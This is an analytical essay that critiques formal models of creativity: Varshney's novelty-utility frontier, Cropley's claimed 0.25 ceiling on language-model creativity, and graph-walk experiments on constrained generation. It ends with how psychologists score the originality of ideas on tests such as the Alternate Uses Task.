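In 2020 Lav Varshney added a requirement of intentionality, that the artifact must convey something its maker intended. A cook, for example, might have to make a soup that reminds diners of the seaside. According to Varshney and Varshney, this requirement makes the attainable region smaller and creativity harder. They argue that safety requirements on AI systems have the same effect, and so lead to banality. The fixed-set proof shows only that the region doesn't grow. It shrinks only if the requirement rules out something the canteen needs for its best menus. Banning the combination of cabbage and banana, which lies below the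 frontier, would not affect those menus.

Lav Varshney meant these limits to apply to every creative system. The University of Illinois' *A Mathematical Theory of Creativity* says this holds "whether human, machine, or hybrid" and compares the limits to those that thermodynamics sets for energy systems. The limits therefore give no reason to think that machines must be less creative than people. They also do not show how close any particular system is to the curve, and a system well below it can still improve in both novelty and utility.

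The theorem also leaves out what Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes the rules of a field instead of working within them. *Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory of relativity and the shift to sun-centred astronomy as examples. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) proposes formal definitions of novelty and transformational creativity, but no tradeoff between novelty and utility. If a change of rules adds new artifacts to the set, the maximum can rise at every level of utility. For example, a canteen that learns to make cold soups might find one that is both stranger and better than beetroot and coffee.

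### A ceiling of 0.25 for language models

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, argued in 2025 that language models in particular have a limit. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes the argument. After "The cat sat on the", a language model gives the word "mat" a high probability. Cropley counts it as effective, his term for useful, but not as novel. "Red wrench" or "growling cloud" would be novel, but neither makes much sense. He treats novelty as whatever effectiveness leaves over, so N = 1 − E, and multiplies the two:

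C = E × N = E(1 − E) = 0.25 − (E − 0.5)².

A square is never negative, so C can't exceed 0.25, and it reaches 0.25 only when E is 0.5. Words with an effectiveness of 0.9 or 0.1 both score 0.09.

Cropley then compares this figure with the Four C model, a scale of human creativity that runs from mini-c (personal interpretations) through little-c (everyday creativity) and Pro-c (professional work) to Big-C (legendary achievements). The abstract of his preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, places the limit at the boundary between little-c and Pro-c, or between amateurs and professionals. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2025), Cropley says that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that an LLM never will.

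The algebra is correct, but it doesn't depend on any property of language models. For any number E between 0 and 1, E(1 − E) is at most 0.25, whoever chose the word. If a language model assigned probabilities to the words of *Hamlet*, none of Shakespeare's words would score above 0.25 either. Cropley allows people to combine extreme novelty with extreme effectiveness, so he is scoring people by a different rule, and the difference he finds between people and models comes from that rule.

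His premise that a word's probability measures its effectiveness also fails in simple cases. Suppose a model gives "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.2 each. If English had only one of these words, that word might get a probability of 0.4. Its effectiveness would then double by his measure, though it would fit the sentence no better. A common mistake can also be more probable than the right answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defends a related tradeoff between creativity and factual accuracy, arguing that sampling in a way that favours probable words gives accurate but repetitive text. But it also notes that a model's probabilities can be spread across many words either because the model lacks knowledge or because the context leaves the next word open. When the context is open, an improbable word can be perfectly good.

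The rule is harder to apply to whole texts. If each word of a 100-word story has a probability of 0.5, every word reaches the maximum score of 0.25. But the probability of the whole story is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the same rule makes its effectiveness, and therefore its creativity, practically zero. Averaging the word scores avoids this result, but the average may not reflect a very unusual plot told in quite ordinary sentences.

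The second premise is that novelty and effectiveness are exact complements, which Dolan notes is a linear approximation. The table shows how much the ceiling depends on this premise.

| Assumed relation | Effectiveness at the peak | Highest possible E × N |
|---|---|---|
| N = (1 − E)² | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| N = 1 − E (Cropley) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| N = 1 − E² | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| N = √(1 − E²) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
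| N and E independent | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first four rows all describe a strict tradeoff, in which more effectiveness always means less novelty, but their ceilings range from 0.15 to 0.50. The ceiling also depends on the formula for combining the scores. Kim and Runco's geometric mean with equal weights would turn Cropley's 0.25 into 0.5 for the same output, so the comparison with the Four C model needs evidence that 0.25 means the same on both scales. Cropley also cites studies in which AI-generated stories and solutions ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of human work, but these describe how certain systems performed at the time and can't establish a permanent ceiling.

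Other researchers treat novelty and utility as separate qualities. *Creative Priming* (2026) scores a language model's originality as the distance of a response from a reference set, and its effectiveness as the quality of the response, so the two scores need not add up to one. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) define a creative outcome as "implausible utility", meaning that it seemed unlikely to be useful but was. Cropley's formula excludes such outcomes because it defines implausible words as useless.

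Cropley's study also leaves out searching and checking. According to Dolan, it assumes that a model either always picks the most probable word or samples in a simple way, and it doesn't cover every prompting strategy or later editing by people. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* points out that people outside research usually use a language model as part of a larger system, which can do more than pick one word after another.

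Selecting from many drafts makes a large difference. If only 1% of a model's drafts are both very novel and very useful, a single draft will almost certainly fall short, but the chance of at least one success among 500 independent drafts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. Selection also requires recognising the good draft. Software can do this for mathematical proofs, including those found by AI, but no equally reliable test exists for novels.

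According to a leading theory, people also create by producing many candidates and keeping the best. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, describes makers who generate ideas without knowing which will work and then keep the ones that do. In Simonton's formula, an idea is more original the lower its initial probability, and utility is a separate factor. Leaving out surprise and setting utility equal to probability gives Cropley's formula, which describes a maker who always knows in advance how useful each idea is, and whose most useful ideas are always the most obvious.

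Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* collected replies to Cropley, mostly from business people. James Lei, who runs a legal technology company, makes the strongest of these objections, calling creativity "generation plus selection against a purpose". Iliya Rybchin, an AI consultant, calls the ceiling a math error because whoever has the most dots to connect should win. But the algebra contains no error, and having many dots doesn't show which connections are useful. Scifolio's blog post *AI, Math, and the Myth of Infinite Creativity* (2025) concludes that Cropley has shown only that current models, under specific assumptions, can't maximise novelty and effectiveness together. Even this seems too generous, since Cropley assumed the exact tradeoff rather than measuring it in the models.

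To establish his conclusion, Cropley would need to measure the utility of whole texts without relying on the model's own probabilities, and to score people on the same scale. He would then have to show that texts high in both novelty and utility are so rare in a model's output that no practical amount of prompting, sampling and selection could find them. Even then, "never" would be too strong, because unrestricted sampling gives every possible text some chance of appearing.

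### Constraints that leave only unlikely choices

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, argue almost the opposite, that strict requirements produce surprise in good fiction. A writer's choice has to suit the characters, the plot, the language and the theme all at once. If each of these four requirements independently rules out 80% of the options, fewer than two in a thousand survive (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). They conclude that hardly anyone would have predicted the surviving choices without knowing the requirements.

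In one of their examples, from the film *L.A. Confidential*, the detective Ed Exley insults a woman in a bar because he takes her for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star. She is the real film star. The mistake surprises the audience, but earlier scenes have prepared for it by introducing a prostitution ring that sells this kind of resemblance. Exley also knows little about Hollywood, and his partner, who recognises her, says nothing because he enjoys a bit of drama.

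This thesis can be true of many works even if the maximum never rises, as an invented set of endings for Cropley's sentence shows. Suppose the story needs an ending that names part of a sailing ship, such as a capstan, the drum that sailors turn to raise the anchor.

| Ending of "The cat sat on the …" | Probability without requirements | Surprisal (nats) | Part of a ship? | Rhymes with "cat"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
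| mat | 0.60 | 0.51 | no | yes |
| sofa | 0.25 | 1.39 | no | no |
| windowsill | 0.10 | 2.30 | no | no |
| capstan | 0.04 | 3.22 | yes | no |
| growling cloud | 0.01 | 4.61 | no | no |

Without requirements, the highest surprisal is 4.61 nats and the probability-weighted average is 1.06. Under the ship rule only "capstan" is left, so both are 3.22. The rule lowers the maximum by removing the nonsense endings, as the fixed-set proof allows, but it roughly triples the average by also removing the clichés, which were far more probable than the nonsense.

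Zou and Xu go too far when they call this a mathematical necessity. If the ending has to rhyme with "cat" instead, the only one left is "mat", the most predictable word in the table. Both rules remove four of the five endings. The few options that remain are improbable only if the requirements exclude the choices people would have made anyway. Zou and Xu do say that all the relevant requirements must apply, and that satisfying only some of them can still produce mediocre work. But the mathematics does not guarantee that a full set of requirements will exclude the obvious choice.

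The example also shows why Zou and Xu reach such a different conclusion from Cropley. Cropley calculates both novelty and effectiveness from the same probability, so one has to fall as the other rises. Zou and Xu use two probabilities, one without the requirements and one with them. Without context, "capstan" has a probability of 0.04. After several pages about a ship's cat that likes to sleep on the capstan, a model might give it 0.7. Novelty is then 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and effectiveness is 0.7, so their product is 0.67, well above Cropley's ceiling.

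Zou and Xu express their thesis with mutual information:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where X is the writer's choice and Y stands for the requirements. H(X), the entropy, is the average surprisal of the choice before anyone knows the requirements, and H(X | Y) is the average once they are known. The subtraction keeps nonsense from scoring well, because a random word is as hard to predict with the requirements as without them. But Zou and Xu also write that H(X) rises automatically as the requirements tighten, which is a mistake. In the cat example H(X) is 1.06 nats whichever rule the writer then adopts. Only the surprisal of the chosen ending can go up, and under the rhyming rule it goes down.

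They tested the idea on 20 passages of published fiction in English and Chinese. An experienced writer rewrote each passage to make it more formulaic. In a passage by Stephen King, for instance, a character's "bolt of fright" was changed to feeling "a little bit tired". They then used a small language model, Qwen1.5-7B, to estimate the average surprisal of both versions, once alone and once after the preceding text. In all 20 pairs, the preceding text lowered the surprisal of the original more than that of the rewritten version. The average reduction was 0.69 bits per token (a word or part of a word) for the originals and 0.32 for the rewritten passages.

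This result supports a link between good writing and fit with the story, but not the claim that good writing is less predictable. Without context, the original was less surprising than the rewritten version in 10 of the 20 pairs, and the averages were almost the same, at 4.33 and 4.27 bits per token. Zou and Xu describe such pairs as a small number and say their prediction concerns only the effect of context. Even that effect is partly a product of the rewriting, because the writer deliberately loosened each passage's connection to its story. The model's training data may also have included some of the published books, which would make the originals easier to predict once the preceding text had identified the book.

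## A graph task that scores utility by logical constraints, and what small language models did on it

Measuring how close a system comes to the best possible artifacts requires knowing what it could have made, and nobody can list every possible soup or novel. In 2025 two groups avoided this problem by giving language models small artificial worlds in which software can check every answer. Nagarajan and colleagues scored each output as correct or incorrect and as seen or unseen. Schapiro and colleagues set out to score both novelty and utility by degree. They found that the models' answers became less novel as the number of requirements grew, and called this a fundamental characteristic of today's language models. But their artificial world always contained answers that were more novel than the models' and met every requirement, so the experiment doesn't show that the requirements limited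 how novel an answer could be.

### Siblings and triangles

Both worlds are graphs, networks of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Nagarajan and colleagues modelled theirs on wordplay such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The joke works because "sneakers" is linked to both shoes and spies. Their family-tree task, called sibling discovery, has the same structure, with a parent linking two siblings. The model never receives the whole graph, so it has to learn the links from the training triplets and recall them when it generates a new triplet.

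The task is hard because the parent comes last. Language models normally learn to predict each token from the tokens before it. By the time the model has to predict the parent, it has already seen both siblings, so it only needs to look up the parent they share. It doesn't learn to make a new triplet the easiest way, by picking a parent first and then two of its children. Instead it has to learn which child can follow which. If 100 parents have 50 children each, there are 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings but only 5,000 links between parents and children.

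Triangle discovery is harder still. The model has to name three nodes with an edge between each pair, so each choice depends on the other two. No order of writing the nodes makes the task easy. The same triangle with its nodes in a different order doesn't count as new.

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training) to predict all the tokens of an answer at once. Its score, the share of outputs that were correct, unseen and different from each other, rose nearly fivefold on both tasks. Under ordinary training, the main problem was usually that models repeated training examples rather than producing incoherent outputs. Both methods used the same graph, so a shortage of new triplets did not cause the low score under ordinary training.

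Nagarajan and colleagues also put a random string in front of each training example and gave the model new random strings in the test. The model then produced varied and correct answers even when it always chose the most probable next token. They say they don't understand why this works.

In a more realistic test, they trained GPT-2 models to summarise news articles. They expected better summaries to be less varied, because the task leaves little room for invention, so they compared models at the same level of quality. The larger models trained to predict several tokens at once gave slightly more varied summaries, though the gain was not always noticeable on one of the two collections of articles. Quality and variety can therefore conflict as a model trains, but a better training method can still give more variety at the same quality.

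### Walks between concepts

Schapiro and colleagues built a graph in which each node stands for a concept and each labeled edge stands for a relation between two concepts. An artifact is a walk, a route from one node to another along the edges. With real concepts, a walk from "cat" to "sea" might go through "ship", since some cats live on ships and ships sail the sea. The experiment uses meaningless codes instead, with three capital letters for each concept and one lowercase letter for each relation. The edges run both ways because language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and the researchers didn't want this weakness to affect the results.

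A prompt names a start node u and an end node v. It also gives an inclusion set I of labels that the walk must use and an exclusion set X of labels that it must avoid. Either set can be empty. The novelty of a walk P with h steps is

N(P) = α_h·h + α_r·S(P),

where S(P) is the average surprisal of the labels along the walk, and α_h and α_r are weights that the researchers choose. Longer walks and rarer labels therefore score higher. The utility of P as an answer to prompt x is

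U(P; x) = (1 + α_I·|I|) × (1 + α_X·|X|) if P runs from u to v and obeys every constraint, and 0 otherwise.

Here |I| and |X| are the numbers of labels in the two sets, and α_I and α_X are two more weights. A model's creativity is the average of U × N over all test prompts.

Suppose the only labels are a, b, c and d, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.15. The prompt asks for a walk from CAT to SEA that uses b and avoids d. A model answers with a walk that goes from CAT to HAT along an edge labelled a, then to SUN along b, then to SEA along c.

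1. The surprisals of the three labels are −ln 0.5 = 0.69, −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and −ln 0.25 = 1.39, so their average is 1.46.
2. With both novelty weights set to 1, novelty is 3 + 1.46 = 4.46.
3. With both utility weights set to 0.5, one constraint of each kind gives a utility of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.
4. The product is 4.46 × 2.25, or about 10.0.

The next table scores four other answers to the same prompt beside this one.

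| Labels along the walk | Steps | Average surprisal | Novelty | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 2.30 | 3.30 | 2.25 | 7.4 |
| a, b, c | 3 | 1.46 | 4.46 | 2.25 | 10.0 |
| a, b, c, c, c | 5 | 1.43 | 6.43 | 2.25 | 14.5 |
| a, c (no b) | 2 | 1.04 | 3.04 | 0 | 0 |
| b, d (d forbidden) | 2 | 2.10 | 4.10 | 0 | 0 |

This design goes further than the sibling and triangle tasks. Outputs in those tasks always have the same form as the training examples, while a walk can have any length. Nagarajan and colleagues require only that an output be coherent, meaning that the right edges exist. Schapiro and colleagues add rules about content, which can vary from prompt to prompt. Their novelty score can also differ between two unseen answers, but it is more doubtful whether their utility score varies by degree.

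### Degrees of utility that come from the prompt

All three valid walks in the table have a utility of 2.25. For any one prompt, utility is either zero or a number that the prompt fixes in advance, so among answers to that prompt it is a yes-or-no measure, like coherence in the sibling task. If the prompt had no constraints, the same three-step walk would have a utility of 1, even though it would still contain b and avoid d. The size of a nonzero score therefore depends on how much the prompt required, not on how good the answer was.

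A walk that violates one of five constraints therefore scores the same as a walk to the wrong place. A simple graded alternative would be to score the share of constraints a walk satisfies, which would give the first walk 0.8. *CREATE* (2026), a benchmark that also treats artifacts as paths through a graph, gives every path its own quality score, so two valid paths can differ in quality.

The utility of a valid answer also depends on the prompt's mix of constraints. With weights of 0.5, a valid answer has a utility of 3 if the prompt has four inclusion constraints, but 4 if it has two constraints of each kind. The formula doesn't measure which prompt is harder to satisfy.

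Because utility grows with the number of constraints, the creativity score (novelty times utility) can rise while novelty falls. For example, a walk with a novelty of 4.46 and no constraints scores 4.46, while a walk with a novelty of 3 and one constraint of each kind scores 6.75. The score therefore can't be used to detect a tradeoff between novelty and utility, and Schapiro and colleagues were right to look at novelty on its own.

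The novelty score has a different weakness, which is that detours raise it. The five-step walk in the table is the three-step walk plus a pointless trip from SEA back to SUN and then to SEA again. This detour raises the novelty from 4.46 to 6.43 and the creativity score from 10.0 to 14.5. Length can also outweigh rarity. A six-step walk that used only the most common label would have a novelty of 6.69, twice that of a direct link with the rarest label.

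Schapiro and colleagues use path length and label surprisal as a stand-in for semantic distance. But the prompt already fixes the distance between the start and end concepts, and a longer path doesn't increase it. The joke about spies and shoes takes only two steps, from "spies" to "sneakers" and from "sneakers" to "shoes". The formula would usually give a rambling six-step explanation a higher novelty score, though few people would prefer it to the joke.

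Giving label surprisal more weight would avoid some of these problems, but only if some labels are rarer than others, as the definition requires. If all 26 letters were equally common, every label would have a surprisal of ln 26, or about 3.26, and only the number of steps would distinguish one walk from another.

The formula also contains no reference set, so a walk copied whole from the training data would score as highly as a new one. Schapiro and colleagues therefore test models only on pairs of start and end nodes that don't appear in the training data, so a model can't answer by repeating a complete training example.

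### Training and testing the models

The researchers built a random graph with 17,576 nodes, one for every code from AAA to ZZZ, and 52,728 edges, so a node has six neighbours on average. To make training examples, they first turned edges into one-step problems in both directions. They then picked random pairs of nodes and random constraints, usually only a few, and used breadth-first search to find a valid walk of up to ten steps. This search tries all the one-step routes, then all the two-step routes, and so on until one works.

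The test uses pairs of nodes whose shortest path has one to six steps. Each pair appears at six levels, with zero to five constraints, and each constraint is randomly chosen to require a label or forbid one. Since the training walks could have up to ten steps, the test can be solved without walks longer than those the models had already seen, although the definition of a walk allows them.

Schapiro and colleagues trained models of about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters from scratch, all using the GPT-2 architecture. Each model gave one answer per prompt using greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. As in the sibling task, the models had to recall the edges from memory.

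Larger models and models with more training had higher creativity scores. Scores also depended on depth, which is the number of layers, or stages of calculation, and width, which is how many numbers represent a token at each stage. Among the largest models, creativity peaked at about 8 layers and was much lower with 2 to 4 layers or with 12 or more. At all three sizes, the best ratio of width to depth was between 200 and 300. The researchers suggest that shallow models have too few stages to plan a constrained walk, and that narrow models have too little room to represent many different concepts.

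These figures aren't quite consistent. In a model of this design, each layer has about 12 × width² parameters, so eight layers at a ratio of 200 would mean a width of 1,600 and about 246 million parameters. A model with 100 million parameters and a ratio of 200 to 300 would have only about five or six layers. The researchers also say they kept depth times width roughly constant within each size group, but halving the depth and doubling the width doubles the number of parameters. Some of the differences between shapes may therefore be due to differences in size. A best depth probably exists, since very shallow and very deep models both did badly, but its exact value is uncertain.

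In the models with 1 and 10 million parameters, hallucinations, meaning nodes or edges that don't exist, were several orders of magnitude more common than any other error. At 100 million parameters, hallucinations fell sharply, and what the researchers call invalid paths became almost as common. The researchers conclude that larger models make subtler errors.

That may be so, but the comparison uses shares of all failures, and an error's share can rise without the error becoming more frequent. Suppose that in 1,000 answers each, a small model makes 890 hallucinations and 10 invalid paths, while a large model makes 10 of each. Invalid paths rise from about 1% of failures to 50% only because the large model has learned the graph better and hallucinates less.

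Schapiro and colleagues also report that harder prompts made models fail by breaking utility constraints, not by giving answers that lacked novelty. The scoring guarantees part of this result. Every walk has at least one step and therefore some novelty, so no valid answer can fail for lack of it.

The main result was that the average novelty of the models' answers fell as the number of constraints rose. This happened at every model size, even after a hundredfold increase. To isolate the effect of complexity, the researchers had divided novelty by the average for one-step walks with the same number of constraints.

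### More novel answers were available

Schapiro and colleagues compare this decline with Lav Varshney's theorem. The comparison doesn't hold on this graph, because the most novel valid answers don't become less novel as constraints are added.

By definition, a walk can retrace its steps. Any valid walk can go back along its last edge and return, which adds two steps without adding a new label or breaking a constraint. It can repeat this any number of times, so novelty has no upper limit, with or without constraints. The claim that the highest attainable novelty falls as required utility rises is therefore false for the graph task as the researchers define it.

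Banning repeated nodes and limiting routes to ten steps would make the maximum finite but still leave many long routes. In a random graph of this size and density, two nodes are connected on average by about 3 six-step routes, 16 seven-step routes and 3,400 ten-step routes that never repeat a node. If all letters were equally common, about 50 of the ten-step routes would satisfy three random inclusion constraints and two random exclusion constraints. The longest answers would therefore usually be as long with five constraints as with none. Only the label part of the maximum would fall, because there would be fewer routes to search for rare labels.

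Adding constraints also never forces a model to give a shorter answer. The researchers took the required labels from a known shortest walk between the two nodes and the forbidden labels from outside that walk, so the known walk satisfies the constraints at every level. Since no shorter walk connects the two nodes, every valid answer to a six-step problem has at least six steps, whether the prompt has no constraints or five. A model that always gave a shortest valid walk would have the same length score at all six levels.

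So the decline must have other causes. For example, the constraints may have changed which problems the models solved. Suppose a test has 100 two-step problems and 100 six-step problems at each level. Without constraints, a model solves 90 of the short problems and 60 of the long ones, always by a shortest route, so its valid answers average 3.6 steps. With five constraints, it solves 80 short problems and only 10 long ones, and the average falls to 2.4 steps. Average novelty, as measured by length, has dropped by about a third, although the model's answers to individual problems have not become shorter.

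This explanation applies if the average covers only valid answers. If failed walks count as having no novelty, the fall in the example is steeper, from 2.7 steps to 1.1. If they count at full value, the average includes the novelty of output that doesn't do the task. Dividing by the average for one-step walks doesn't correct any of this, because the mix of longer problems can still change.

Alternatively, the models may have taken more detours when they had no constraints. Novelty as the formula measures it would then really have fallen, but that would hardly mean the models had become less creative.

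Comparing only the problems that a model solved at every level would separate these explanations. The test suits this comparison well because the same pairs of nodes appear at each level and the constraints are chosen at random. The result would be good evidence on whether adding requirements lowers the novelty of a model's output, which is the intervention version of the tradeoff claim. Without this comparison, the decline may mainly show that models have more trouble following harder instructions.

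Even a decline of this kind would not show that a model trying to be novel has to give up utility, because the models were not trained to be novel. They learned from walks found by breadth-first search, which always finds a shortest valid walk, but the researchers then gave higher scores to longer walks. Greedy decoding makes this mismatch worse because it picks the most likely continuation at each step. Schapiro and colleagues cite earlier graph experiments by Khona and colleagues (2024), in which models tended to choose the shortest of several possible paths.

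A single answer per prompt also shows little about what else a model could have produced. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, distinguish point creativity, the ability to connect distant concepts in one response, from distributional creativity, the ability to give different responses across repeated attempts. They found that a model may do well on one and poorly on the other. GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the Divergent Association Task, but 39 of its 40 lists of unrelated words contained "quasar". On the graph task, researchers could sample several hundred walks per prompt and have software keep the most novel valid one. The tradeoff might then look quite different, since a model may be able to produce many valid walks that it doesn't rank first.

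The experiment also lacks a baseline for the best available answer. The researchers found a valid reference walk for every prompt, but they used it to make sure that each prompt had a solution and chose it to match the length of the original shortest walk, so it doesn't measure the highest possible novelty. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which tests how language models solve open-ended problems, comes closer to providing such a baseline. It scales each solution's novelty against that of an optimal reference solution, which serves as a practical upper bound.

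For the graph, a program could calculate the bound exactly if walks had a maximum length, such as ten steps. For each length, it would record the highest total surprisal of any walk that reaches a given node after using a given combination of the required labels. Five required labels have 32 combinations, so one prompt needs 17,576 nodes × 32 combinations × 10 lengths, or about 5.6 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. If the models' novelty fell while the bound stayed level, the weakness would be in the models, but if the bound fell too, the graph would be at least partly responsible.

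### From letters to research ideas

Schapiro and colleagues use their result to explain why AI-generated research ideas often look novel but prove hard to carry out. They match each kind of constraint with requirements that such ideas commonly fail to meet. Exclusion constraints stand for avoiding unrealistic assumptions and unaffordable experiments. Inclusion constraints stand for describing the plan in enough detail and including a proper baseline, an existing method to compare with the new one.

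The experiment contains no research ideas, so this is an analogy, and it fits some failings better than others. Forbidding an unrealistic assumption may leave nothing of a novel idea that depends on it, just as forbidding a label can rule out a whole walk. The analogy is weaker for a missing baseline, because a scientist can usually add one to a plan without making the idea any less novel, while a required label has to be part of the walk itself. Even so, the easiest way to include the label may be a detour, which the formula counts as extra novelty.

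The graph task also doesn't capture differences of degree that matter in research, such as how strong a baseline is or how detailed a plan is. It records only whether a required label is present.

As further support, Schapiro and colleagues cite Shashidhar and colleagues' 2025 study of test questions written by language models. The models that wrote the most varied questions often wrote less factually valid ones. This correlation across models doesn't show that making one model's questions more valid would make them less varied. The study also measured variety within a set of questions, which the graph experiment did not.

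The prediction about larger models has the least support. The largest model tested on the graph had about 100 million parameters, one-twentieth as many as the Gemma model in the sibling task, and the leading models of 2025 were much larger still. More importantly, larger models can be better even if novelty falls at every size as constraints are added. Suppose novelty falls from 3 to 2 in a small model and from 6 to 4 in a large one. Both lose a third, but the large model's answers to the hardest prompts are more novel than the small model's answers to the easiest. In the graph experiment, the combined creativity score rose with model size.

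Later results with much larger models also suggest that the ability to combine ideas improves as models become more capable. *CreativeBench* (2026) reports that scaling helps combinatorial creativity more than exploratory creativity, where exploratory creativity means finding new artifacts within a field's existing rules. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in that study, improved at combining ideas and got slightly worse at exploring. Scores on KOMBINE, a later benchmark from Schapiro's group that uses real concepts, correlate at 0.61 with models' general ability, according to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*. These results make it harder to infer a lasting ceiling from three groups of small models, but they don't show that the tradeoff disappears in large ones, because a combined score can rise while novelty and utility still conflict.

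Schapiro and colleagues are more confident in some parts of *Combinatorial Creativity* than in others. The abstract attributes the tradeoff to "creativity algorithms in general" and describes its persistence as "casting doubt on the long-term creative potential of LLMs in their current form". The discussion suggests that the tradeoff is a fundamental characteristic of today's LLMs, but then says more cautiously that it "might also plague the frontier models". The limitations mention the artificial data and small models, and leave larger models to future work. The cautious wording fits the evidence much better, since the researchers tested only one model design, one training objective and one way of choosing answers.

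In their appendix, the researchers suggest changing all three: using other designs, using training objectives such as the multi-token prediction that worked in the related task, and letting models criticise and revise their own answers. They did not test any of these on the graph task. If one of the changes kept novelty constant as constraints were added, the tradeoff would be a property of the models they trained and not of creativity algorithms in general.

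## How psychologists score the originality and usefulness of ideas

Psychologists have been scoring ideas such as new uses for a brick since the 1950s. Software can check whether a walk through a graph obeys its constraints, but there is no list of correct answers for ideas like these. Psychologists have several ways to calculate novelty, which they usually call originality. For usefulness, they still rely mostly on people's judgment or only check that an idea makes sense.

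Most of the ideas that psychologists score come from tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In the Alternate Uses Task, which goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, people have a few minutes to list unusual uses for a common object, such as a shoe or a paper clip. In *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, Warne, Golightly and Black (2022) call the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking the most widely used measures of creativity. These tests have a verbal version with written answers and a figural version in which people draw.

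Researchers can calculate four scores from the answers. Fluency is the number of valid ideas, flexibility is the number of different kinds of idea, originality is how uncommon the ideas are, and elaboration is how much detail they contain. *Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* (Reiter-Palmon, Forthmann and Barbot, 2019) gives the example of an invented person who lists 13 uses for a cardboard box. Two don't count, because "growing vegetables in it" repeats the earlier "flowerpot" and "feed the box to your car" makes no sense, so fluency is 11. The 11 ideas fall into seven categories, such as furniture and games, so flexibility is 7. Originality is harder to score. Using the box as a basketball hoop or to measure a room is equally rare in the example, but the raters give the hoop 3 out of 5 and the measuring tool 5.

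### Rarity

The most common originality score is rarity, which is one minus the share of test takers who gave the idea. Each idea is therefore compared with the ideas of the other people who took the test. If four out of five people suggest using a brick as a doorstop, that idea's rarity is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2.

| Use for a brick | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | x | x | x | x | | 0.2 |
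| Paperweight | x | | x | | x | 0.4 |
| Bookend | | x | x | | | 0.6 |
| Nutcracker | | | x | | | 0.8 |
| Step | | | x | | | 0.8 |
| Red pigment | | | | | x | 0.8 |
| **Unique ideas** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | |
| **Total rarity** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 | |
| **Average rarity** | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.60 | |

Cleo has the most unique ideas and the highest total, but Eve has the highest average. Cleo's lead comes partly from quantity, since every extra idea is another chance to name something nobody else did. Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum (2009), in *A snapshot of creativity*, report that the number of ideas and the number of unique ideas correlated at 0.89 in a classic study of schoolchildren, and at 0.88 in the large sample that provides the norms for the Torrance tests. With correlations that high, counting unique ideas adds little information beyond counting all ideas.

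Averaging removes the reward for quantity but penalizes people for listing obvious ideas. If Eve had also suggested a doorstop, her average would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.40, even though she would still have thought of the pigment.

Sample size also distorts the scores, because hardly any idea is unique in a very large sample. Suppose the researchers test five more people, and two of them suggest a nutcracker and one suggests a step. Cleo's number of unique ideas drops from 2 to 0, though her answers haven't changed.

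Some researchers use fixed cutoffs instead. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, gave no points for a use that more than 10% of people mentioned, such as tying up hair with a rubber band, and three points for one that fewer than 1% mentioned, such as using it as dental floss. These cutoffs stay the same as the sample grows, but a small sample gives a poor estimate of how common an idea is. Reiter-Palmon and colleagues calculate that if 2% of a sample gives an answer, the sample needs about 200 people for researchers to be reasonably confident that the true figure is below 5%.

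Forthmann, Paek and colleagues (2020), in *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*, used answers from 202 people to estimate how likely people were to give each answer. The reliability of these estimates, roughly the share of their variation that isn't measurement error, was 0.66 for uses of a paper clip. In smaller samples from the same data, it fell to 0.59 with 150 people, 0.47 with 100 and 0.14 with 50. The estimates were least reliable for answers that only one person gave, which rarity scoring rewards most. The researchers recommend samples of more than 300 people.

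Even with a large sample, the scorer has to make some judgments, such as whether "a brick walkway" and "a brick path" are the same idea. Rarity also changes with time and place. Olson and colleagues point out that using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone was a rare answer a decade before their study but had since become one of the most common.

### Ratings by people

Another approach is to ask experts. The psychologist Teresa Amabile published the best-known method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, in 1982. Its judges rate products such as collages, poems or short stories. Kershaw, Bhowmick and colleagues (2019), in *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design*, summarise the rules. Judges need experience in the field, work independently, see the products in random order, and compare them with each other instead of with an outside standard.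 Researchers don't train the judges or define creativity for them, so any agreement has to come from what the judges already know.

Finding experts is expensive, and whether non-experts can replace them as judges depends on the field. Kershaw and colleagues cite a comparison in which college students' ratings of short stories correlated moderately with those of professional writers. For mousetrap designs, neither psychology students nor first-year engineering students gave ratings close enough to those of professional engineers.

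There are no professional judges of uses for everyday objects such as bricks, so researchers usually train students or assistants to rate answers to the Alternate Uses Task. This breaks Amabile's rule against training judges. The raters typically score each idea from 1 (not at all creative) to 5 (very creative), based on whether it is uncommon, remote from the object's ordinary use, and clever.

Researchers often measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give the same ideas nearly the same scores and close to 0 when their scores are unrelated. The figure can describe a single rater or the average of several. If it is r for one rater, then for the average of k raters it is

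R = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r].

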